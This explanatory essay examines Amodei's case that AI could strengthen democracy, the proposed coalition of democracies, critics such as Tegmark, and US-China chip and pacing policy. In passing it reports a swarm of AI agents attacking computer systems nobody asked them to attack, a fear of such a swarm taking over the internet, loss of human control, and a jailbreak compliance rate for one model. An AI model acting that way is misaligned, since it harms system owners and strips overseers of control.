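# Dario Amodei's argument that AI could strengthen democracy and the rule of law

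## What Amodei claims about AI and democracy

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He started the company after leaving OpenAI, where he was vice president of research, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay about how good the world could become if people keep the risks of AI in check. He makes his argument about democracy in "Peace and governance", the fourth of the essay's five main sections. The others cover physical health, mental health, poverty, and work and meaning.

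Amodei has worked in biology and neuroscience, and he calls himself an "informed amateur" in economic development. He doesn't claim similar expertise in politics or law. He would like a group of specialists, including some from international relations, to write a better version of his essay, and he offers his own as a "starting prompt" for them.

Amodei hopes AI can strengthen liberal democracy and the rule of law. In a liberal democracy, voters choose their leaders, and law and individual rights limit what those leaders may do. The rule of law means that the same public rules bind everyone, including the government, and that officials and judges apply them impartially.

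### Powerful AI and the limits of intelligence

Amodei assumes in the essay, without trying to prove it, that very capable AI is coming, and asks what could happen in the five to ten years after it arrives. He uses "powerful AI" to mean a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do from a computer. It can work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks. It has no body but can operate robots and laboratory equipment remotely. It runs as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

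In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026, he repeated the definition and wrote that it might be one to two years away, or considerably further. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he thought it likely if scaling, which means training models with ever more computing power, kept working for another year or two. The date matters to his politics because he wants democracies to be ahead when the technology arrives, and by his own forecasts they have little time left to get there.

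How much would a country of geniuses change? To answer this, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. The marginal return to an input is the extra output that one more unit of it brings while the other inputs stay fixed. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes to ask the same about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? He lists five things that can hold intelligence back:

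- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and machines get built at their own pace;
- missing data;
- intrinsic complexity, as in chaotic systems that nobody can predict far ahead;
- constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the behavior of governments;
- the laws of physics.

Over time, he expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits, though never all of them.

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, and many could have come earlier. For instance, scientists knew of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system for some 25 years before anyone realized it could edit genes. He takes this as a sign that a shortage of talent limits progress, and he predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten.

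Amodei is less sure about economic development, where human constraints and complexity matter more, and even less sure about governance. Politics adds a difficulty that medicine lacks, because a rival government may have powerful AI too.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama doubts that bad government results from a lack of intelligence. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, a column from October 2025, he recalls an engineer at a leading AI firm who suggested that AI could soon supply clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama answers that people already know what a good water system looks like, but residents do not want to pay more for one, unionized workers fear for their jobs, business owners object to torn-up streets, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many poor countries, armed "water mafias" also resell water at extortionate prices.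 He writes that a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles and still have no way to overcome them.

"No way" seems too strong, because a very capable adviser could help a mayor design compensation for the workers or a tariff that poor households can afford. Amodei also thinks intelligence helps with some political skills. His example is Srđa Popović, who helped to topple the Milošević government in Serbia and has written about how to turn a population against a dictator. But Fukuyama's case does show that agreement is often what is missing. Human constraints in biology are usually just obstacles, whereas public consent is part of what Amodei wants to protect in a democracy, so AI cannot simply bypass it. He accepts this for economic policy, which he thinks governments should not turn over to an AI even if it could plan an economy.

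### The argument in four premises

Amodei's argument in the governance section can be divided into four steps, and he is much more confident in some than in others.

1. AI has no structural advantage for democracy. A structural advantage is a tendency of a technology to favor one side whoever tries to steer it. Amodei believes AI has such a tendency toward better health and less poverty, and sees "no strong reason" to expect one toward democracy and peace. He adds that AI will probably make propaganda and surveillance much better, which helps autocrats. He states this premise firmly.

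2. Democracies must therefore be ahead when powerful AI arrives. He holds the goal strongly, because he finds AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate". He is more tentative about the means, an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies gains a lead and uses it to deter rivals and attract partners. That is his "current guess".

3. Given that lead, AI may come to favor democracy inside countries as well. Here he has "some optimism". He thinks free information and better lives stand a good chance of gradually tilting the world toward democracy, and he warns of a long fight with no assured victory.

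4. AI could also improve the democracies that already exist, by making courts more impartial, helping citizens find common ground and delivering public services to everyone entitled to them. This is where he is least confident. He calls the ideas "somewhat vague" and concedes that they may be "unrealistically utopian".

Other scholars share the worry in the first premise. Boix, in *AI and democracy*, a chapter for an Oxford handbook, finds that AI's effects on information seem to strengthen states' ability to monitor and repress. But the second premise doesn't follow from the first alone. If AI favors nobody by nature, the outcome depends on what people do with it, and racing for the lead is only one option. Amodei reaches the second premise by also judging that an authoritarian lead would be worse than the dangers of racing.

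He also assumes that the leading states will remain democratic. By January 2026 he was himself warning that they might not. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* applies this warning to his own company, which has a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense. The article argues that Anthropic's products could help strengthen autocracy at home.

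Amodei's third premise, that AI may "structurally favor democracy everywhere", can seem to reverse his first. The two are consistent only if "structurally" means something different in each. In the first premise, the word describes AI in itself. The third assumes that democracies already control the best systems, so the advantage comes from who holds the technology. The third premise therefore fails if the second does.

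One of his two main reasons for the third premise is that better lives promote democracy. He says they have done so historically, "to at least some extent", and points out that mental health, well-being and education all correlate negatively with support for authoritarian leaders. The correlation doesn't show what happens when a dictatorship delivers the better lives and takes the credit. The gains also may not spread. Boix warns that AI may bring production back to rich countries and deindustrialize poorer ones, which would weaken the economic conditions that keep democracies stable.

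The fourth premise is the most independent of the four. A court or benefits office could use AI well whichever country leads in the technology, as long as its own country remains a democracy. Amodei's doubts about the fourth premise therefore do little to weaken the other three.

### The history he invokes

Amodei opens the governance section with failed predictions. He accepts that technology and economic growth have tended to bring democracy and peace, but calls this "a very loose trend", with recent backsliding. Even that may overstate the trend over a longer span. A post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, notes that through most of history denser and more developed economies were associated with less political freedom, and that the pattern reversed only in the last few centuries.

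The best known of the failed predictions dates from February 1989, when the Cold War was ending. In *Have We Reached the End of History?*, Fukuyama (1989) suggested that the world might be reaching the end point of humanity's ideological evolution, with Western liberal democracy as the final form of government. He took the idea from the German philosopher Hegel, as interpreted by the Russian émigré Alexandre Kojève. On this view, conflicts between large ideas drive history. Hegel saw Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806 as a victory for liberty and equality, the ideals of the French Revolution. HeVthought people could spread those principles and apply them more fully, but not improve on them. Fukuyama's evidence was that liberalism had no serious rivals left and that both the Soviet Union and China had begun to reform.

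Amodei says this final triumph "hasn't happened yet". That is fair, but Fukuyama placed the victory mainly in the realm of ideas and called it "as yet incomplete" in the material world. He expected the ideal to prevail there in the long run, so thirty disappointing years are evidence against his claim but don't refute it.

Amodei's next example is China. Twenty years ago, he writes, US policymakers believed that free trade would liberalize the country as it grew richer, and "that very much didn't happen". Fukuyama had already rejected the view that liberal economics inevitably produces liberal politics in 1989, because he thought both depended on a prior change in people's ideas. He did think abundance helped stabilize liberalism once those ideas were in place. If he was right, neither trade nor AI-driven growth can be counted on to spread democracy without that change in ideas.

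Amodei's last example is the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia at the end of 2010. Protesters organized partly through social media, and many observers concluded that the internet favored democracy. Amodei now finds it plausible that the internet helps authoritarian governments more. He gives China and the Arab Spring about a sentence each, which is enough to caution against confident forecasts but shows little about AI itself.

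Amodei lists Fukuyama among the disappointments but then adopts his vision as a goal. He writes that if the coalition succeeds, the result could be an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had in 1991, when the Soviet Union fell. Fukuyama expected liberal ideas to win because they had no serious competitor left, whereas Amodei wants democracies to hold their advantage through economic and military strength built on AI.

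### A long-run tendency and a short-run danger

In the governance section, Amodei writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He is much more hopeful in the closing section, where he argues that ordinary moral intuitions, followed far enough, lead almost by themselves to democracy, the rule of law and the ideals of the Enlightenment. Few people deny that children should not die of preventable disease, and from there it is easy to argue that everyone's children deserve the same protection. Most agree that people who hurt others should be punished, and it is a short step to wanting punishment to be consistent from one person to the next. People also want control over their own lives. Amodei sees at least a "statistical tendency" toward democracy and the rule of law, though he does not call the outcome inevitable.

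He illustrates the point with Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games*. Its hero, from a rich and peaceful civilization called the Culture, travels to a cruel empire that picks its leaders through an elaborate game. He beats the emperor, and Amodei takes this as a sign that the Culture's values are a winning strategy even in the empire's own game.

The novel is poor evidence for this, partly because Banks decided who won. According to The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, the Culture has no laws and nothing we would call a government, and AI Minds hold all the power, so it has neither democracy nor the rule of law. The victory is also not a fair contest of values. Kara.Reviews' *The Player of Games* describes how the Culture manipulates its own player into the mission and dismantles the empire from within. Amodei presumably has in mind the Culture's kindness and freedom,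 not how it is governed. In November 2026 he called AI-led governance a "terrible idea", as Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* reports. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as writing that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

The two passages can both be true even without the novel. A tendency that holds over centuries can still include terrible decades, as the twentieth century showed. Amodei's wording also leaves room for failure, since he writes that humanity "was already headed" toward democracy and that AI offers an "opportunity" to arrive sooner, which people could miss.

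But this reconciliation works only if societies can recover from their mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each decade carries a 5 percent chance of a permanent dictatorship. The chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent, and it keeps shrinking after that, however strongly people lean toward democracy. The tendency toward democracy could reassert itself in the past because dictatorships fell. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" implies that AI could make a political victory last, and he gives no reason why only democracies could win such a victory.

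The tendency must also survive the arrival of powerful AI, and Amodei's other statements give reason to doubt that it will. In May 2025 he told Axios that the balance of power in a democracy is "premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value". Yet in the essay's section on work, he expects AI eventually to become so capable and cheap that most people may have little left to contribute economically. Together, these claims imply that AI could remove one of the supports of the tendency he is counting on.

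Others have made this case. In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) suggests that industrialization may have helped democracy spread, and that automation could reverse the process by making labor less valuable and giving elites less reason to share power. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) likewise traces modern democracy to an unusual set of conditions that may not last. Theories about why democracy spread are hard to test, so neither argument proves that it will recede. But both weaken the inference that democracy will keep spreading because it spread over the last two centuries. Moral intuitions may well keep pulling people toward equal rights, but rulers would have less reason to grant those rights if they no longer needed people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers.

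## The proposed coalition of democracies and its critics

The entente strategy is Amodei's proposal for how democracies could be ahead when powerful AI arrives. An entente is a friendly understanding between states, usually looser than a formal alliance. Amodei took the name from a paper that RAND, an American policy research organization, was preparing in 2024. His fullest later version of the plan, from June 2026, doesn't use the name or cite the paper.

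### How the strategy would work

Training a leading AI model takes huge numbers of specialized chips, and companies in a handful of democracies make the best ones, along with the machines that produce them. Amodei wants the coalition to start by securing this supply chain and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access, mainly through export controls, which are government limits on selling goods abroad. Meanwhile, the coalition would scale up its own models quickly, since even a temporary lead would help.

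The coalition then uses its lead to gain "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. It also offers a carrot, a share in the benefits of powerful AI, to more and more countries if they support its efforts to promote democracy. As the coalition grows, the countries outside it become more isolated. Eventually even the worst adversaries are better off if they stop competing and accept the same offer.

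Each step in the strategy depends on the one before. If rivals obtain the chips, the coalition's lead shrinks, and so does its military superiority. Its offer to share AI's benefits with countries that support it also becomes less attractive if a rival sells something nearly as good for less.

Amodei compares the offer loosely to "Atoms for Peace", which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953. Under the plan, the United States would help other countries use nuclear energy for power, medicine and research, and an international agency would make sure they did not divert the material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 for this purpose. The comparison fits the trade Amodei has in mind, but it also shows that recipients can misuse such help. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

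AI would be harder to police than nuclear fuel. Inspectors can count fuel rods, but a model that helps design drugs can also sort through intercepted messages with little outward sign. The coalition could keep the models on its own servers and cut off any member that abused them, but members would then depend on the goodwill of whoever ran the servers.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT whose research group works on AI safety, replied to Amodei the same month. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) argues that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. Tegmark expects the race to end in loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. He calls it a "suicide race" because, unlike an arms race that leaves the winner better off, both sides lose if either reaches the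 finish.

His main premise is that companies are closer to building human-level AI than to controlling it. Most alignment work, he writes, trains models not to say bad things, which is different from training them not to want bad things. Companies spend much less on control than on capability. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling such a system. This is a fair demand, since the technology's failure could be permanent, but the lack of a plan in 2024 doesn't show that nobody will find one in time.

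Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals, such as discovering drugs or driving cars. Governments would set safety standards for it, as they do for medicines and aircraft. Human-level AI would have to wait until its developers could give a numerical guarantee of safety. Regulators already ask for such numbers for jet engines, whose permitted failure rate Tegmark puts below 0.0001 percent per hour. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt these rules out of self-interest, without needing a treaty first. Later they could harmonize their standards and press other countries to follow.

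The comparison with medicines is weaker than it looks. A government gains nothing from letting its citizens take unsafe drugs, but it might accept a risky AI system in the hope of a military advantage. It is also hard to keep AI systems limited to tools, because a tool usually becomes more useful as it needs less supervision.

Tegmark says that supporters of the entente agree with him that AI could escape human control, and differ only in predicting that they will avoid it. A simple game illustrates how much that difference can matter. Its invented scores, which rate each outcome from the democracies' point of view, are 100 for a democratic lead, 80 for restraint on both sides, 10 for a lasting authoritarian lead and 0 for loss of control. If both sides race and nobody loses control, each side is equally likely to win.

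| Who races | Low risk of losing control (10% if one side races, 20% if both do) | High risk of losing control (80% if one side races, 90% if both do) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 | 80 |
| Only the democracies | 90 | 20 |
| Only the authoritarian rival | 9 | 2 |
| Both | 44 | 5.5 |

When the risk is low, the democracies do better by racing, whether or not their rival does. When it is high, they score 80 if both sides hold back but only 20 if they race alone. If the rival races, however, they still score slightly better by racing too. Tegmark's argument therefore works only if China stops as well. One commenter under *The Hopium Wars* objects on these grounds that the winning move is an agreement, which is different from not playing.

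The result also depends on how bad an authoritarian lead would be. Suppose such a lead scores 40 because dictatorships may soften or fall. In the high-risk column, standing aside while the rival races now scores 8 and joining in scores 7, so the democracies should hold back even if the rival does not. Someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is worse than extinction would give an authoritarian lead a negative score, and would race a determined rival even at high risk.

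Amodei would object to treating the risk as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI is a roll of dice with fixed odds and says that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Tegmark could accept that people's choices change the odds, but he objects that choosing to race makes them worse.

### The security dilemma and China's response

A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which arms in response and leaves both less safe. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) comes close to making this objection. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but he thinks an overwhelming American lead could make China think its chance to act is running out. He cites a 2025 report from FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan,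 attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort if they believed US companies were close to human-level AI.

Amodei's own language makes this fear more reasonable. In June 2026 he compared a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to World War II Marines facing medieval swordsmen, and a government that believed him would have a strong reason to act early.

The best reply is that a close race may be more dangerous than a lopsided one. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, warns that companies in a close race would release models faster and test them less, and that governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also expects a large American advantage to deter aggression and improve the prospects for safety talks. This is plausible once the lead is secure, but the security dilemma is most acute earlier,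 while one side is pulling ahead and the other can still act. Anthropic says little about that period. The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is a partly reassuring precedent. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States to end it, but hurried to build its own bomb.

Chinese reactions to Amodei's September 2026 essay were hostile. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the US seeks "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wants China to cooperate in slowing AI down while he openly seeks to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The People's Daily Online article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial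 interests* (2026) makes the same charge more bluntly.

Anthropic stands to gain if its Chinese competitors lose access to chips, which is a reason to check its factual claims carefully. But a commercial motive doesn't make the argument wrong. Xiang's complaint is harder to dismiss, although rivals have cooperated on these terms before. The United States signed arms control treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting Soviet access to Western technology.

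*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter in The Straits Times, argues that it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after labels such as "authoritarian" and "grave danger". It cites a study in which negative portrayals of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate, though it acknowledges that the study did not cover political leaders. The American and Chinese presidents did discuss AI that autumn.

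Some engineers who build Chinese models also express distrust. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match his specialist skills within a year, yet feels he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", since other companies would go on without him. He especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. One blog post can't represent Chinese researchers, but it shows that a lead Amodei presents as protection can provoke distrust in China.

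### From an entente to a coalition with entry rules

Anthropic made the most detailed case for a lead over China in AI in a May 2026 paper, which describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened export controls and stopped "distillation attacks", in which Chinese labs use fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models and train their own models on them. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules. In the second, the United States has failed to act. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains ground by quickly deploying cheap systems at home and abroad.

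Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. Yet it says only that American models lead by "at least several months". It attributes the small gap to smuggling, distillation and Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers. In one smuggling case, US prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. A skeptic could conclude instead that chips matter less than Anthropic believes. However, executives at leading Chinese labs also name the chip shortage as a main constraint, which gives Anthropic's explanation some independent support.

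The paper also argues that who leads in AI matters for safety. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests that used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These results are about misuse by people and don't show that American labs are any better at keeping control of a system more capable than its makers.

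In June 2026 Amodei developed his entente proposal into a plan for a coalition with terms of membership. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate safety rules, spread AI's economic benefits, defend one another and cooperate if AI caused mass unemployment. Each would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties.

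The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and then admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards. Ideally the whole world would join, with each state keeping full authority over its own affairs. Admission therefore seems to depend on how a government uses AI, and a monarchy that accepted limits on surveillance might qualify without holding elections. This would make the coalition easier to enlarge, but it weakens the link Amodei drew in 2024 between the coalition and promoting democracy. He also names no body to judge whether a member, including the United States, had broken the terms.

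The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls the plan "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes the more practical objection that if the dangers are as large as Amodei thinks, rules cannot apply only to the coalition's members. The institute wants the United Nations to develop ways to verify what AI developers do, and it wants an authority beyond any one coalition to restrict the most dangerous systems. A coalition could probably start sooner than a UN body that needs the consent of rival powers. But the institute is right that an engineered virus or an uncontrolled AI system from outside the coalition would threaten its members too.

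The offer to share AI's benefits also depends on American reliability. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department cited undefined security concerns in ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that two leading American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days that month. A country deciding whether to rely on the coalition for AI would have to consider that access could be cut off again.

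### Slowing down while keeping a lead

In 2024 Amodei wanted the coalition to scale quickly. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Amodei's first reason was that AI progress was accelerating sharply because AI increasingly helped to build the next generation of AI. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. This brought him much closer to Tegmark's view of the danger, though not to Tegmark's remedy.

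Amodei proposed three steps. First, every leading AI company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

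*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile commentary, quotes Amodei's view that democracies can slow AI development and stay ahead if the slowdown is "limited by the lead" that American companies hold. If they slowed by more than that, he argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead, run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and perhaps gain military dominance. He therefore wants to protect the lead by refusing to sell China chips or chipmaking equipment, stopping unauthorized distillation and improving security at AI companies. Export controls now also serve to allow more time for safety work, since a nine-month lead allows at most nine extra months of it and an 18-month lead allows twice as much.

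The logic holds, but the lead is shorter than Amodei wants until tighter controls widen it. He thinks an extra "year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, while Anthropic in May was sure of a lead of only several months. The democracies would also have to divide that time between safety and military superiority, which was the lead's purpose in the 2024 plan. If companies use all of it for safety, none is left to deter a rival. It is also unclear how to measure the lead. Bauschard notes that the United States could have the best model while China has AI running in more factories, vehicles and hospitals.

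In his November essay Amodei again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposed a law that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait voluntarily. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's answer on China is that the United States has other ways to restrain its rival and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also backed three bills on chips.

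The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, projects that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The model's uncertainty is wide, but delays of that size could fit within a lead of several months.

Lifland objects that no lead over China could supply a long enough slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international deal. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He and Amodei now both want to slow down, and they disagree mainly about how long safety work will take. A much larger lead could provide a year or two,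 but only an agreement could provide many years.

China would need a reason to sign an AI deal. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten tighter trade restrictions to secure mutual limits. The threat works only if agreeing would bring China relief from trade restrictions. Amodei wants to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls", which removes one of the main rewards American negotiators could offer.

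### What governments have done

US policy has followed Amodei most closely on denying chips to China. In May Anthropic pointed out that export controls covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so Chinese companies could train models on banned chips in Southeast Asian data centers. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January for a bill to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed it. Stan reports that in September Amodei again asked Washington to act. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the government's response in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since November 19, the government has required a license for advanced chips intended for data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

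Washington may not keep to this policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a choice between strict enforcement and a transactional approach that makes controls part of wider dealings with China. Its analysts expect a policy between the two. Amodei's plan needs strict enforcement, because every concession on chips would shorten the time available for safety work.

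Talks with China have moved more slowly. Before a US-China dialogue on AI in September 2026, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use it to discuss pacing frontier AI development. IFP, a think tank, recommended using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. During Xi Jinping's state visit that month, the White House announced steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it would not slow AI development.

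Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks included that agreement. A deal on pacing would need far more, because each government would have to be able to check how much computing power the other was using and for what.

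## Whether AI would weaken or strengthen authoritarian rule

Even a secure lead in AI for the democracies would leave most of the world's dictators in office. Amodei treats the fight between democracy and autocracy inside each country as a separate problem. He thinks AI could help democracy there in three ways if democracies control the best systems. Better lives would make people want more say in government. Information that nobody can censor would undermine rulers who depend on censorship. Dissidents everywhere would have an AI adviser as skilled as the Serbian activist Srđa Popović.

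### Prosperity and the demand for self-government

Amodei expects people to want more self-expression once their other needs are met, and he counts democracy as one form of it. He also writes that authoritarianism "thrives on fear and resentment", which healthier and happier people should feel less. Social scientists have argued over a similar idea since the 1950s. Rich countries are democracies far more often than poor ones. This may be because growth turns dictatorships into democracies, or only because it keeps existing democracies from collapsing.

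In *Modernization* (1997), the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi studied 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 and found little sign that growth made dictatorships more likely to democratize. Democracies did survive much better in rich countries, and none had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. If Przeworski and Limongi are right, AI-driven growth would protect new democracies but wouldn't create them. The protection isn't complete, because in 2020 the V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy, although Hungary was far richer than Argentina had been.

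In *Income and Democracy* (2008), Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors tested whether each country became more democratic as its own income rose, rather than comparing rich countries with poor ones. This method removes the influence of anything about a country that stays the same, such as its colonial history. With those influences removed, the link between income and democracy disappeared in the postwar data. They suggested that events long ago had set some countries on a path toward both wealth and democracy.

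Boix disagreed in a 2011 article, *Democracy, Development, and the International System*. Using data going back to the nineteenth century, he found that growth did promote democracy, but that the effect depended on which great powers dominated the world at the time. This finding is the best support for Amodei, because he makes his prediction only for a world led by democracies. But the evidence is limited because democracies have led the world in only a few periods.

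Amodei could also answer that nobody has yet seen growth on the scale he imagines. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is 20 percent annual growth, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person within five to ten years. But the effect on democracy may depend more on who receives the money than on how much there is. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy, partly because a government funded by oil can keep taxes low and buy support. A ruler who collected the income from a country's data centers would be in much the same position. The route through economic growth seems the weakest of Amodei's three.

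### What censorship prevents

Amodei writes that repressive governments survive by denying people a certain kind of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, every onlooker can already see that the emperor is naked. When a child shouts it, they learn nothing new about the emperor, but they now know that everyone else has heard it too. Similarly, most citizens may despise a ruler and still stay home because each thinks the others are loyal or afraid.

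The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much a crowd's behavior can depend on a few people. In a hypothetical crowd of 100, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must already be protesting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0 and will protest alone, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, then the third, until all 100 are protesting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the crowd's opinion of the government would be almost the same, but nobody would join the first person and the protest would end with one participant.

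People also need to know how many others are protesting. Someone who would join a march of 20 people will stay home while 30 march if censors hide the march. In Leipzig in the autumn of 1989, weekly demonstrations grew from a few thousand people to about 70,000 on October 9, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, as each one showed the rest of the city how many would come.

Amodei hopes that democracies could provide channels of information and AI services that autocracies lack the technical ability to block or monitor, but he doesn't explain how. A government that can't block a particular service can still shut off nearly all internet access, as Iran's did for about a week in November 2019 during protests over fuel prices. Satellite links can get around a shutdown, but they need terminals on the ground, which the police can confiscate.

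Many people also don't look for censored information when they can get it. In an experiment published in 2019, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave Beijing university students free tools for getting past China's internet censorship. About half never used them, and almost none of the others read blocked foreign news. When the researchers also used quizzes for a while to encourage students to read such news, many kept reading it afterward and became more critical of the government. A chatbot might reach uninterested people more easily than a newspaper does, since someone who uses it for homework can ask about politics in passing.

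China's government has anticipated this, and since 2023 its rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36 percent of them and Baidu's refused 32 percent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models each refused less than 3 percent. In the US government test that Anthropic cites, DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. Users may find this kind of censorship harder to notice than a blocked website, because they can get an answer without realizing that it is incomplete.

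Outsiders can undo some of the censorship in Chinese models. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, and in 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained one to answer questions that the original avoided. But most people in China use the versions that Chinese companies run.

### Whether AI persuasion favors the truth

Even if information flowed freely, democracies would still have to compete with propaganda. Amodei thinks they could win this "information war" with better AI, mostly by countering attacks, and without spreading propaganda of their own. That would be easier if AI were better at persuading people of true claims than false ones.

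An early experiment was encouraging. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), believers in conspiracy theories explained their evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo rebutted it over three rounds of conversation. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect remained two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the AI's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The journal *Science* later issued a warning about the paper because its description of who qualified for the analysis did not match the published data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026, and the reduction was still about 20 percent among the 2,044 people in the main analyses.

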